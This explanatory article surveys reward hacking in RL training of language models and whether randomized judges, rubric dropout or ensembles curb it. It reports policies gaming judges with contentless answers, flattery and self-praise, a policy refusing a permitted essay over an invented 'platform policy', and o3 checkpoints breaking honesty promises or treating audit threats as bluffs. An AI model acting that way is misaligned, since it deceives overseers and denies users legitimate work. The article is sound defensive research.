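# Fixed and randomized evaluators: does unpredictability reduce reward hacking, and what does it cost?

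## What a fixed evaluator is, and what can be made random

Developers train large language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, something scores them, and an update makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of answer that scored well. The model in training is called the *policy* because it acts as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The *evaluator* is whatever turns a response into a score or a verdict. It can be a suite of software tests, a reward model (a network that predicts which answers people prefer), a second language model acting as judge, or a human auditor.

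A *fixed evaluator* applies the same scoring rule to a given response every time. A *randomized evaluator* leaves part of the rule to chance, such as which judge marks the response, which criteria count, or which cases get an in-depth check. Tax offices have long picked some returns at random for inspection so that nobody can plan around it. The question here is whether randomness also makes a language model's evaluator harder to exploit, and what drawbacks it has.

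### The training loop

Most recent experiments with language-model judges use an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, and the evaluator gives each a reward. The algorithm then works out how each response did relative to its group, raises the probability of the ones that did better than average, lowers the probability of the rest, and moves on to the next prompts. The relative score is the *group-normalized advantage*:

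advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four responses get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful response gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. If three of the four succeed, each success gets only +0.58 and the failure gets −1.73. If all four get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group's rewards contribute nothing to the policy update.

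So adding the same bonus to every response in a group changes nothing, and a rare success counts for a lot. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained with groups of eight. By their formula, the only response of the eight that the judge accepts has an advantage of about 2.5, while each accepted response has about 0.5 when six are accepted. On a prompt too hard for the policy, a response that fools the evaluator may be the only one in the group that earns any reward, and it then gets the larger advantage.

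*What Broke & Why* (2026) treats several variants of GRPO as the original with one or two parts swapped. Some of these swaps affect the formula above. Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, while DAPO changes which groups contribute to the update (*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, 2026).

In mathematics, a program can easily compute the reward by comparing the final answer with the correct one. No such program exists for medical advice, so developers write a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria that a judge uses to score the response. Suppose "tells the patient to seek emergency care" has weight 5, "asks about current medication" has weight 3 and "uses clear language" has weight 2. A response that meets the first and last criteria earns 7 out of 10, or 0.7. Rubrics may also list faults. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026)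 gives a formula in which a response earns a fault's weight when the judge finds the fault absent.

### Blind spots

Essay-marking software had this problem well before language models did. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, describes a program that he and three undergraduates wrote in 2014 to generate gibberish essays from one to three keywords. He submitted the essays to e-rater, the scoring engine behind a practice site for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. E-rater estimated vocabulary quality from the length and rarity of the words, and it favoured long essays. Of 38 submissions, 16 received the top mark of 6, including one that contains the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." Of those 16, 14 were 950 to 999 words long.

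A *blind spot* is a kind of bad response that a given evaluator scores well. Long strings of rare words were one of e-rater's blind spots. *Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure, or while worsening it. A student who memorizes impressive words to get a higher score from the machine is reward hacking, and so is a language model that drifts towards its evaluator's blind spots over thousands of updates.

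The blind spots of language-model judges can be cruder than e-rater's. Lyu and colleagues gave 14 junk strings to judges that compare an answer with a reference solution. One judge accepted a lone "{" as correct on 63% of problems and the bare words "Thought process:" on 61%. Another, xVerify, accepted none of the strings on more than 0.4% of problems. Blind spots therefore differ between evaluators, and the case for switching between evaluators depends on this. A blind spot also does no harm until the policy happens to produce the junk, because an update can only reinforce a response the policy has written.

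Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, put the matter into one line:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

In these terms, reward hacking happens when training raises the average bias while true quality stalls or falls. Nobody can observe true quality directly, so researchers estimate it with a stronger *gold judge*, which only checks the results, while a cheaper *proxy judge* supplies the training reward. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a gold judge that cost twenty times as much as the proxy, too much to run on every response. The gold judge makes mistakes too, but being too strict or lenient by a constant amount only shifts its whole score curve up or down, and cannot make the curve fall while the proxy's score rises.

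Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed evaluator gives the policy a stable target, because it rewards a criterion the same way at every step. A policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary satisfies "well-organized" on every prompt that carries the criterion, whatever the rest of the answer says, and each step reinforces the habit. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe the same problem statistically. Many rubrics would be reasonable for a given prompt, but most systems train on only one, and Shan and Shao see reward hacking as overfitting to that one.

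### What chance can choose

The most direct option is to keep several judge models, or several wordings of one judge's instructions, and pick one at random to score each response. *AgentTune* (2026), a toolkit for training agents that use software tools, picks a wording at random on every call so that a policy cannot fit itself to one prompt. This helps only to the extent that the judges or wordings have different blind spots. If they all give higher scores to longer answers, a policy can still raise its score by writing more, whichever one is picked.

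Selecting the criteria at random varies the rubric while keeping the same judge. Yang and colleagues drop a random subset of the criteria from the reward at each training step, so that no single criterion counts every time. This addresses over-optimization of a single criterion, but it helps much less when the judge is too generous on all of them.

Random audits apply a low-effort check to every case and a high-effort check to a few. The chance that a case gets the high-effort check is its *audit probability*. This can vary between cases, and the rule that sets it can itself cause problems. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models report which factors drove their answers, and an auditor checks some of the reports. When the audits depended on what the report contained, a simulated rational agent left out real causes. Adding a minimum audit rate that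 didn't depend on the report's contents restored truthful reporting. Real language models shifted in the same direction, though the paper presents this as a plausibility check rather than proof.

The *draw* is whatever chance selects on one occasion, such as a judge, a set of criteria, or a decision to audit. The inspector must also decide how much to reveal about the draw. *Commitment*, also called inspector leadership, means publicly binding oneself to an inspection rule before the other party acts. *Ambiguity* arises when the inspector leaves people unsure of the audit probability itself. Taxpayers who know that 2% of returns are audited face a plain risk, but if they can't tell whether the rate is 2% or 20%, they also face ambiguity.

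Instead of randomizing the evaluator, a developer can use an *ensemble*, in which several evaluators score the same response and the developer takes the average or the lowest score. Suppose one judge gives a piece of gibberish 1 and another gives it 0. Picking one judge by a fair coin flip gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.5. Taking the mean gives 0.5 every time, and taking the lowest score gives 0. Picking at random and taking the mean give the same average reward, so any case for picking at random has to rest on something else, such as having to run only one judge per response.

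### When the draw happens

If each response in a group is graded on its own random draw of criteria, identical answers can get different scores. For example, two identical answers might name the right drug but omit its side effects. If one is graded on the drug and the other on the side effects, the first scores 1, the second scores 0, and the update favours one of two identical texts. These differences cancel out over many steps, but at each step they add noise to the comparison that GRPO learns from.

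For this reason Yang and colleagues make one draw per group, so all responses to a prompt are judged by the same criteria. Different prompts within a training step get different draws, and the next step brings new ones. A developer could instead use one judge for every prompt in a step, which keeps comparisons fair within the step but lets the standard change abruptly from one step to the next. AgentTune makes one draw per judge call. Its judge can score responses one at a time, which gives one draw per response, or rank a whole batch in a single call, which gives one draw per group.

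A designer can also draw the evaluator at random once, at the start, and keep the result secret. This achieves very little inside a training loop, because the policy learns from its rewards over thousands of steps and ends up facing an ordinary fixed evaluator. Secrecy works better against someone who must act before seeing many scores, such as a student taking an exam once.

### Noise that nobody designed

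Language-model judges are already somewhat random, even when nobody intends it. A language model picks each next word by a weighted random choice. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that a setting called *temperature* controls this choice. At a temperature of zero, the model should always pick the most likely word. Above zero, the same judge can give different judgments of the same response.

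In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI models choose between the same two answers fifty times on each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on that task. Setting the temperature to zero reduced these differences but did not eliminate them. The answers were deliberately close in quality, so verdicts would probably vary less on easier comparisons. Rubric marking can also be inconsistent. In *RAR²* (2026), from Tencent's Hunyuan team and several universities, unstable criteria made up more than 40% of the training signal on HealthBench, a medical benchmark.

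It is tempting to think that a judge this erratic must at least be hard to exploit. The arithmetic in *RAR²* suggests otherwise. Let q be the probability that the judge passes a particular response. The variance of its verdicts across a group then splits in two:

variance of verdicts = variance of q between responses + average of q(1 − q)

The last term measures how much the judge's verdicts vary when it rereads the same answer, and averaging K readings divides it by K. A blind spot is an error in q, which averaging does not change. If a judge passes gibberish nine times in ten and an honest attempt three times in ten, gibberish scores higher on average whether the judge reads each answer once or a thousand times.

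Measurements at different temperatures fit this. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the typical spread of a judge's repeated scores from 0.07 to 1.01, but its average scores tracked the true ordering equally well at every temperature. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), a judge marked physics answers against a false model solution. Its average error stayed between 0.358 and 0.369 at all three temperatures tried, about three times the error with a correct solution. In *RAR²*, lowering the temperature so that the judge always took the most likely word made it steadier but reduced its agreement with experts by more than 15%.

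Designed randomness differs because it changes the rule that applies, so it can change the average bias. In Yagubyan's data, for example, one judge tended to prefer whichever answer came first, which won the majority in 21 of 29 tasks. A developer who always shows the same model's answer first gives that model an advantage. Choosing the order by coin flip leaves the judge as biased as before, but the bias then helps each model equally often and averages out over many comparisons.

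### Average reward, and an agent that weighs its chances

So far we have described the policy as something that training changes. The policy responds to a prompt, and training uses the advantage to update the model's weights. This process doesn't require the policy to represent the evaluator, let alone the probability of an audit. Turner (2022) argues more generally in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" and need not become something the agent wants.

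For a policy like that, averages do most of the work. Suppose an exploit earns 1 when it slips through and −1 when an audit catches it, and audits reach one case in ten. The exploit averages 0.8. If honest attempts average 0.5, training will tend to favour the exploit, and it makes no difference whether the developer announced the audit rate or hid it. An audit rate of one in four would bring the two level. (GRPO's rescaling within each group bends these figures somewhat.)

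Some models do reason about their grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model a *reward-seeker* to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. They took checkpoints from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training, and fine-tuned copies on invented documents about the grader. A late checkpoint broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The fine-tuning didn't reward either behaviour, so changing the model's beliefs about the grader was enough to change what it did. The averaging account above leaves out this effect.

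*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, reports related reasoning in the same training run. As training went on, the model's reasoning more often included speculation about hidden tests and about whether a monitor could see its actions.

Announcing an audit rate does nothing against the averaging policy, but it could deter this kind of agent before any audit takes place. It could also fail if the agent doesn't believe the announced rate. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes prompts stating that some percentage of responses "must be checked" for compliance. The late checkpoint was somewhat sensitive to the percentage, but it sometimes exploited the scoring hint even when the stated rate made detection almost certain. In another version, the prompt said that a human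 would review its reasoning after any violation, and the checkpoint sometimes concluded that the threat was a bluff.

Evidence about one kind of target therefore transfers poorly to the other. A GRPO experiment in which random criteria slow reward hacking doesn't show what a model would do if it could guess which criteria were in use. Tax audits and inspection games involve people who weigh their chances of being caught, so their lessons about deterrence apply only to models that do the same. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given range of inputs, so a developer can't simply sort models into the two kinds. The same model might answer ordinary chat questions from habit and reason about its grader when a coding task looks like its training.

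## How policies learn to exploit a fixed judge

A policy can learn to exploit its judge without representing the judge. Suppose a policy that usually works through its maths problems samples eight answers to one of them. Seven are real attempts that fail, and the eighth is only the phrase "Thought process:", which the judge marks as correct. The empty answer gets a large advantage, and the update makes the policy slightly more likely to write it again. When the policy eventually writes it on a different problem, the judge applies the same rule and rewards it again. The phrase can earn a reward on almost any problem, unlike a specific answer such as 42, which earns one only where it is correct.

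The process is self-reinforcing. If each step raised the odds of the empty answer by 5%, its frequency would rise from one response in 1,000 to about 12% after 100 steps and 95% after 200. Real training is less regular, but this is roughly why a run can look healthy for a long time and then deteriorate quickly. An exploit that is already common can become dominant with very little training. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), 56% of the test responses that the verifier accepted were already hacks before GRPO began, and each training run used only 320 responses. The verifier's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

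### Which blind spot comes first

A judge can have many blind spots, and Lyu and colleagues wanted to predict which one a policy would exploit first. They did it with a quantity that a developer can measure before training:

exposure = responses per step × how often the policy writes the pattern × how often the judge accepts it

With 256 responses per step, a junk string that makes up 2% of the policy's output and passes 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step. This rate is the string's exposure. The policy learned to exploit a string in 12 of the 36 main training runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the one with the highest exposure. The string with the highest acceptance rate was exploited first in only six. The exploited strings had each collected between 234 and 804 rewards before their use rose sharply, so a string with twice the exposure needed about half the time.

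In each of four repeat runs, Lyu and colleagues fixed one of the judge's blind spots by adding a rule that rejected a single string, and each time the policy exploited a different string. When the blocked string was the one the policy had previously exploited, exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later than before. A policy can also switch exploits without a patch. Once a string fills nearly every group, most rewards are equal and the string stops becoming more common, so another string that the judge accepts even more often can replace it.

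The policy in these runs was small, and only 19 of its 174,760 natural responses resembled any of the junk strings, so Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned it to produce them. Without this fine-tuning, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. The policy has to hit a blind spot often enough for the rewards to reinforce the behavior.

### Why training follows bias and not noise

The judge's score is true quality plus bias plus noise. Over thousands of scores, quality and bias add up, while the noise mostly cancels out. Suppose honest answers have a quality of 0.5 and no bias, while flattering answers have a quality of 0.3 and a bias of 0.4, so flattery scores 0.7 on average. If each score also has noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, the honest answer still wins about one comparison in three. Over 10,000 comparisons, however, the gap of 0.2 adds up to 2,000 points in favour of flattery, while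 the noise typically shifts the total by only about 40 points. The policy therefore moves towards flattery almost as surely as if the scores had no noise.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, give the equivalent formula for pass-or-fail rewards. If a verifier passes a random share *a* of the bad answers and fails a random share *r* of the good ones, then

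average reward = a + (1 − a − r) × true reward

where the true reward is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one. With both error rates at 20%, good answers average 0.8 and bad ones 0.2. The gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.6, which slows learning down, but good answers still come out ahead.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error on long decimal sums. Random errors mostly delayed learning. For the other kind, the team made the verifier accept any response that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy put it in front of mostly correct working. When it was "python", the policy started writing imitation computer code with made-up output. Gupta and Joshi give the accuracies as 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", against 85.6% with a correct verifier. A policy can write "Certainly!" and still do the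 sum, so this habit did less damage. It still stalled progress, because once every response earned the reward, good answers no longer had an advantage over bad ones.

The verifier's initial error rate poorly predicted how training would turn out. In another test, the verifier accepted answers close to the correct number. Accepting only those above it, or only those below it, produced fewer errors at the start than accepting both, but training ended up worse, apparently because the reward kept pushing the policy to overshoot or undershoot.

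Random errors don't give the policy a trick to learn, but they can still make it perform worse. Gupta and Joshi report that one model reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% without noise, but another model collapsed at 30%. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), the final true reward was 0.82 when the verifier misread each feature 5% of the time and 0.64 when it misread each feature 30% of the time.

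### Empty answers that pass

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the "Thought process:" trick when one of their training runs collapsed. They were training a 7-billion-parameter policy, Qwen2.5-7B, and the much larger Qwen2.5-72B judged each answer by comparing it with a reference answer. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). When the trained policy was given 5,000 new questions, about 94% of its responses contained only "Thought Process:", and the judge scored it at roughly 90% accuracy.

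They then tested ten contentless responses, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution" in four languages, on five sets of questions. Llama-3-70B accepted them 80.6% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. Despite its low average, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted the blank space on 57.7% of the competition problems in the MATH dataset. The judges ran at a temperature of zero, so these errors came mostly from bias rather than random sampling.

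Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges sometimes solve the problem themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution, so that the response under review barely matters. When they removed the question from Qwen2.5-72B's prompt, its error rate on grade-school maths fell from 87.6% to zero, which fits this explanation. They also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter judge on 20,000 opening sentences labelled "wrong", after which it accepted only 0.1% of the contentless responses.

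Newer judges do better, though unevenly. Lyu and colleagues tested two Qwen judges from 2026. One accepted each of their 14 junk strings on at most 1.5% of problems. The other accepted "Thought process:" on 3.2% of problems but a lone "{" on 84.7%.

### Planting a bias on purpose

With an ordinary judge, it's hard to say which bias caused what. Wang and colleagues got around this by building CHERRL, a training environment in which they choose the bias themselves. One judge scores the response against the rubric. A second judge checks for a particular habit, and the policy gets a bonus of 0.5 if the habit is there:

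training reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the habit is present, otherwise 0)

The rubric score on its own measures quality, so the point where the two curves separate is visible. The four habits were using certain words, adding a blessing, praising one's own answer and following a particular format. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each habit on two datasets, VerInstruct (following instructions) and HealthBench (medical questions), for a total of eight runs. Six of them ended in reward hacking, but at very different times. The odds ratio in the table covers the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the habit tended to appear in good answers, and a ratio below 1 means it tended to appear in bad ones.

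| Dataset | Habit that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

On each dataset, the habits associated with good answers became common first, plausibly because training on the real task was already reinforcing them. There were only six runs, but the order stayed the same when Wang and colleagues changed the size of the bonus. Egashira and colleagues similarly found that rare phrases could spread if they tended to appear in correct answers, and died out if they tended to appear in wrong ones.

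The policy never exploited the blessing on VerInstruct or the format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues think these habits were too rare in those runs for the policy to find in time, which fits the exposure account. The other runs did damage the model. After training with the self-praise bonus, it scored 36.1 on HealthBench, down from 42.8 before training, whereas training without the bonus raised the score to 47.4.

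### What better judges change

The obvious remedy is a better judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, from Scale AI, tests how far this helps by training the same model with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, on medical and science questions. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 rechecked the responses but had no influence on training. Every 25 steps, the team looked at the criteria the policy had just started to get credit for and measured the share that all three panel models rejected.

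With the weak verifier, the share of new credit that was undeserved rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end. Each setting had only one run, so some of the difference could be luck, but the gap is large and appears in both fields.

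GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many verification errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of errors was nearly identical. Both verifiers often gave credit when a response met only one part of a two-part criterion, or when it only implied the claim being credited.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tried to improve the judge in a different way, by letting it reason before giving a score. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges on scores from GPT-OSS-120B, which now served as the gold judge, and then used the smaller judges to train policies. The design comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a gold model to train smaller reward models, then optimized policies against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

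Judges that gave a score without reasoning produced the same pattern, which Yang and colleagues also saw when they trained on a full, fixed rubric. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it, and neither did rubrics written by the gold judge. With those rubrics, a 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge about as well as an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (89.7 and 89.3, where 100 is perfect agreement), yet the policies trained against it still hacked it. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore weak evidence of how well it will hold up when a policy trains against it.

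With the reasoning judges, the gold score kept climbing, slowly at first and then steeply after 700 to 1,000 steps. But when Liu and colleagues read the responses, they found that the high scores didn't reflect good answers. When a user asked for a 350-word essay about habits for success, a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B refused, citing a "platform policy". It then wrote a line that looked like the end of the response, added a note praising the refusal, and made up a rule that banned exactly this kind of essay. It did much the same in all of the more than 100 examples that Liu and colleagues inspected.

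The trick fooled the gold judge even after Liu and colleagues rewrote the judge's instructions to target it. A gold judge can't reveal a problem when it has the same blind spot as the proxy. The small judges had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning and may have picked up its blind spots. When the researchers skipped that step, the gold score fell as usual. But the trick also fooled GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. The blind spot therefore wasn't confined to the judges in the experiment, although GPT-4.1 and the gold judge both come from OpenAI. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The policy did less well on the benchmark's hard prompts (39%), and policies from two other base models didn't match it.

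### When the rubric leaves something out

A judge can also apply every criterion correctly and still reward worse answers. The Scale AI team had the panel of three models compare responses from before and after the strong-verifier medical run. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

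The content of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. During training, the responses grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. The team calls the link a correlation because it didn't retrain with rebalanced rubrics.

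With the stronger verifier, overall quality fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. But no verifier can deduct points for a fault that its rubric doesn't mention.

### Three sources of error

The bias term therefore has at least three parts:

judge's score = true quality + judge's own quirk + bias shared by all judges + gap in the rubric + noise

Suppose a response gains 0.3 from each of three scoring flaws, and that one flaw is a quirk of a single judge while all three judges share the other two. If the judge with the quirk does all the scoring, the response gets 0.9 more than it deserves. If a randomly chosen judge scores it each time, then on average the quirk adds only 0.1, but the shared flaws still add 0.6, so the response gets 0.7 more than it deserves.

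Randomizing judges doesn't fix a gap in the rubric, because every judge works from the same list of criteria. Picking criteria at random from that list changes how much each one counts, but it can't add a missing one. Randomizing also doesn't fix a bias the judges share, because the next judge makes the same mistake. Judges may share a lot of bias. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges provide only about two votes' worth of independent information.

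That leaves quirks that one judge accepts and another rejects, like the lone "{". Even here, the other judge has to appear often enough to make a difference. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty verifier with a perfect one on a fixed schedule. Using the perfect verifier once every ten steps was mostly enough to keep runs from stalling. A run heading for collapse still collapsed at that rate, and recovered only when the perfect verifier scored every second step. In most cases the policy kept the habit that the faulty verifier rewarded and learned to combine it with correct answers, so both verifiers accepted its responses.

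## Drawing one judge or averaging them all

Drawing one judge at random gives the same average reward as running them all and taking the mean, and it uses less compute. For a policy that responds only to average reward, the two methods therefore favour the same behaviour, even though a random draw seems harder to exploit because the choice of judge is unpredictable.

### Why the average stays the same

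Suppose the developer draws judge J with probability p(J), and J gives response y the score r(J, y). If the policy writes y with probability π(y), then

expected reward = sum over responses of π(y) × [sum over judges of p(J) × r(J, y)]

The bracket is the weighted average of the judges' scores for y. A fixed evaluator that ran every judge and reported this average would give each policy the same expected reward as drawing one judge does, so the best policy is the same in both cases. This argument requires that the draw not depend on the response and that the policy write its response without knowing the draw.

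Developers often also subtract a penalty for moving away from the model that training started from. They measure this distance as a *KL divergence*, which grows as the new policy's probabilities depart from the old ones. The penalty doesn't involve the judge, so it leaves the argument intact. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, use a standard formula for the policy that maximizes reward minus penalty:

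new probability of y is proportional to old probability of y × exp(average score of y / λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The judges enter only through their average score. The draw therefore saves judge calls and adds noise to each update, but it doesn't move the optimum.

Drawing one judge at random for each response can also cover more judges for the same money. Averaging five fixed judges takes five calls per response and rewards whatever those five overrate, while drawing one of fifty takes one call and rewards only what the fifty overrate on average. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a related result for judges drawn independently from one source, such as repeated training runs of a reward model. As the number of judges n grows, the best policy for their average approaches the best policy for the average of the whole source, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Training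 with a new judge drawn from the whole source for every response targets that second policy from the start.

### Three hacks

Suppose that honest work scores 0.8 with both judges, and that the policy could instead produce one of three hacks.

| Response | Judge A | Judge B | Coin flip, on average | Mean of both | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
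| Hack 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Hack 2 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.7 |
| Hack 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Judge A alone rewards all three hacks. Adding judge B deters Hack 1 because B gives it a low score. The effect is the same whether the developer picks a judge by coin flip or averages the two scores, so it doesn't depend on randomness. By the formula above with λ = 0.1, the odds of Hack 1 against honest work rise by a factor of about 7.4 when A scores everything, and fall by a factor of about 20 under the coin flip or the mean.

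Hack 2 beats honest work under the coin flip and the mean, but fails when the developer takes the lower score. Drawing A less than a third of the time would also stop it, because its average would fall below 0.8. But suppose the policy can also write a mirror image of Hack 2, which scores 0.7 with A and 1 with B. Stopping that one requires drawing A more than two thirds of the time, so no lottery between the two judges deters both hacks, while taking the lower score does. A deterministic ensemble can therefore deter a set of hacks that no lottery over its members would deter.

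Taking the lower score is sometimes worse, though, because one bad judge can block honest work. If B misreads a good answer and gives it 0.3, the answer gets 0.3 instead of the 0.55 it would have gotten from the mean.

Hack 3 scores higher than honest work with both judges, so no sensible way of combining their scores will rank honest work higher. The developer has to change a judge or the rubric. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding such hacks before training starts. One language model writes a response that meets every criterion but is still bad, such as an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France and then places it in Asia. A second model confirms the flaw, and a third rewrites the rubric to catch it, so the method depends on the second model noticing the flaw. After up to seven rounds, the revised rubrics picked the better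 of two answers 77.1% of the time, against 74.0% for the strongest competing method, and they gave the best training results in 13 of 15 settings.

### What happened with ensembles of reward models

Researchers tested averages and lowest scores on reward models before rubrics became common. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. A much larger reward model served as the gold judge. In some experiments they deliberately mislabelled 25% of the training comparisons to approximate the rate at which human annotators disagree.

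They first used *best-of-n*, in which a model writes n responses to a prompt and the evaluator keeps the one with the highest score. They tried values of n up to 12,500. With the mislabelled data, selecting by the mean eventually lowered the gold score, but selecting by the lowest score or with the disagreement penalty did not. This resembles Hack 2, where one judge overrates a response by enough to pull up the mean.

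They also trained policies with PPO, an older relative of GRPO. Using the lowest score or the disagreement penalty reduced the decline, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, they needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, and the final policy was noticeably worse.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less encouraging. To test how different the members of an ensemble need to be, they pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds and turned each into five reward models. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two reward models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different responses out of 16 more than half the time. On a summarization task with best-of-n, responses selected using a single reward model beat the original model's responses 85.3%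 of the time on average. That win rate rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, and to 90% with one whose members didn't.

Five hacks survived even in the more diverse ensembles. About 8% of the assistant answers in the human preference data were in list format, compared with roughly 50% of the model's answers after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers, which avoids numerical errors. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so they were all versions of Hack 3.

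The two teams also disagreed about using the lowest score. Eisenstein and colleagues found it worse overall than the alternatives, though the differences were small and it did slightly better with small reward models on summarization. The training labels may explain the disagreement. Coste's team used labels from a gold model and added random mistakes, which models with different seeds can fit differently. Eisenstein's team used human preferences, from which all the models could learn the same shortcuts. If this explanation is right, Eisenstein's results are the better guide to training on human preferences.

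Developers have since found ways to combine several scores with less compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes one reward model with three output layers, which performed about as well as three separate models. This removes much of the compute advantage of drawing one model at random, but because the output layers share the rest of the model, they probably miss many of the same flaws. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) pools models with adjustable weights and sets the weights by checking sample responses against a gold reward. In the example above, such a check could show that B deserves more weight than A.

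### Where the equivalence breaks

Drawing one judge at random and averaging all the judges are equivalent only if the training algorithm uses the score unchanged. If something rescales or clips the score after the draw, the two methods can give different scores on average.

GRPO does this when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one judge scores a group of three honest answers and one copy of Hack 1. If the coin picks A, the hack scores 1 and the honest answers score 0.8, so the hack's advantage is +1.73. If it picks B, the hack scores 0 and the honest answers still score 0.8, so its advantage is −1.73. These advantages cancel out on average, even though the hack leads by only 0.2 under A and trails by 0.8 under B. Averaging the two judges' scores first gives the hack 0.5 and an advantage of −1.73 every time. Averaging therefore trains the policy away from Hack 1, which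 the coin flip fails to do.

With Hack 2 the result is reversed. The coin flip again gives +1.73 or −1.73, but the mean gives +1.73 every time. In a group like this, the division removes the size of the lead and keeps only its direction, so a random draw works like a vote among the judges, and a harsh penalty in a rare draw counts for no more than a mild one. The effect is weaker in real groups, which contain more than two different scores.

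Dr. GRPO skips the division, so drawing one judge again gives the same average advantage as averaging them all. In the same group, Hack 1's advantage is +0.15 under A and −0.6 under B. These average to −0.225, which is also its advantage under the mean of the two judges. Yang and colleagues prove a similar result for Rubric Dropout, which draws criteria instead of judges. They show that the draw only rescales the average advantage before the division.

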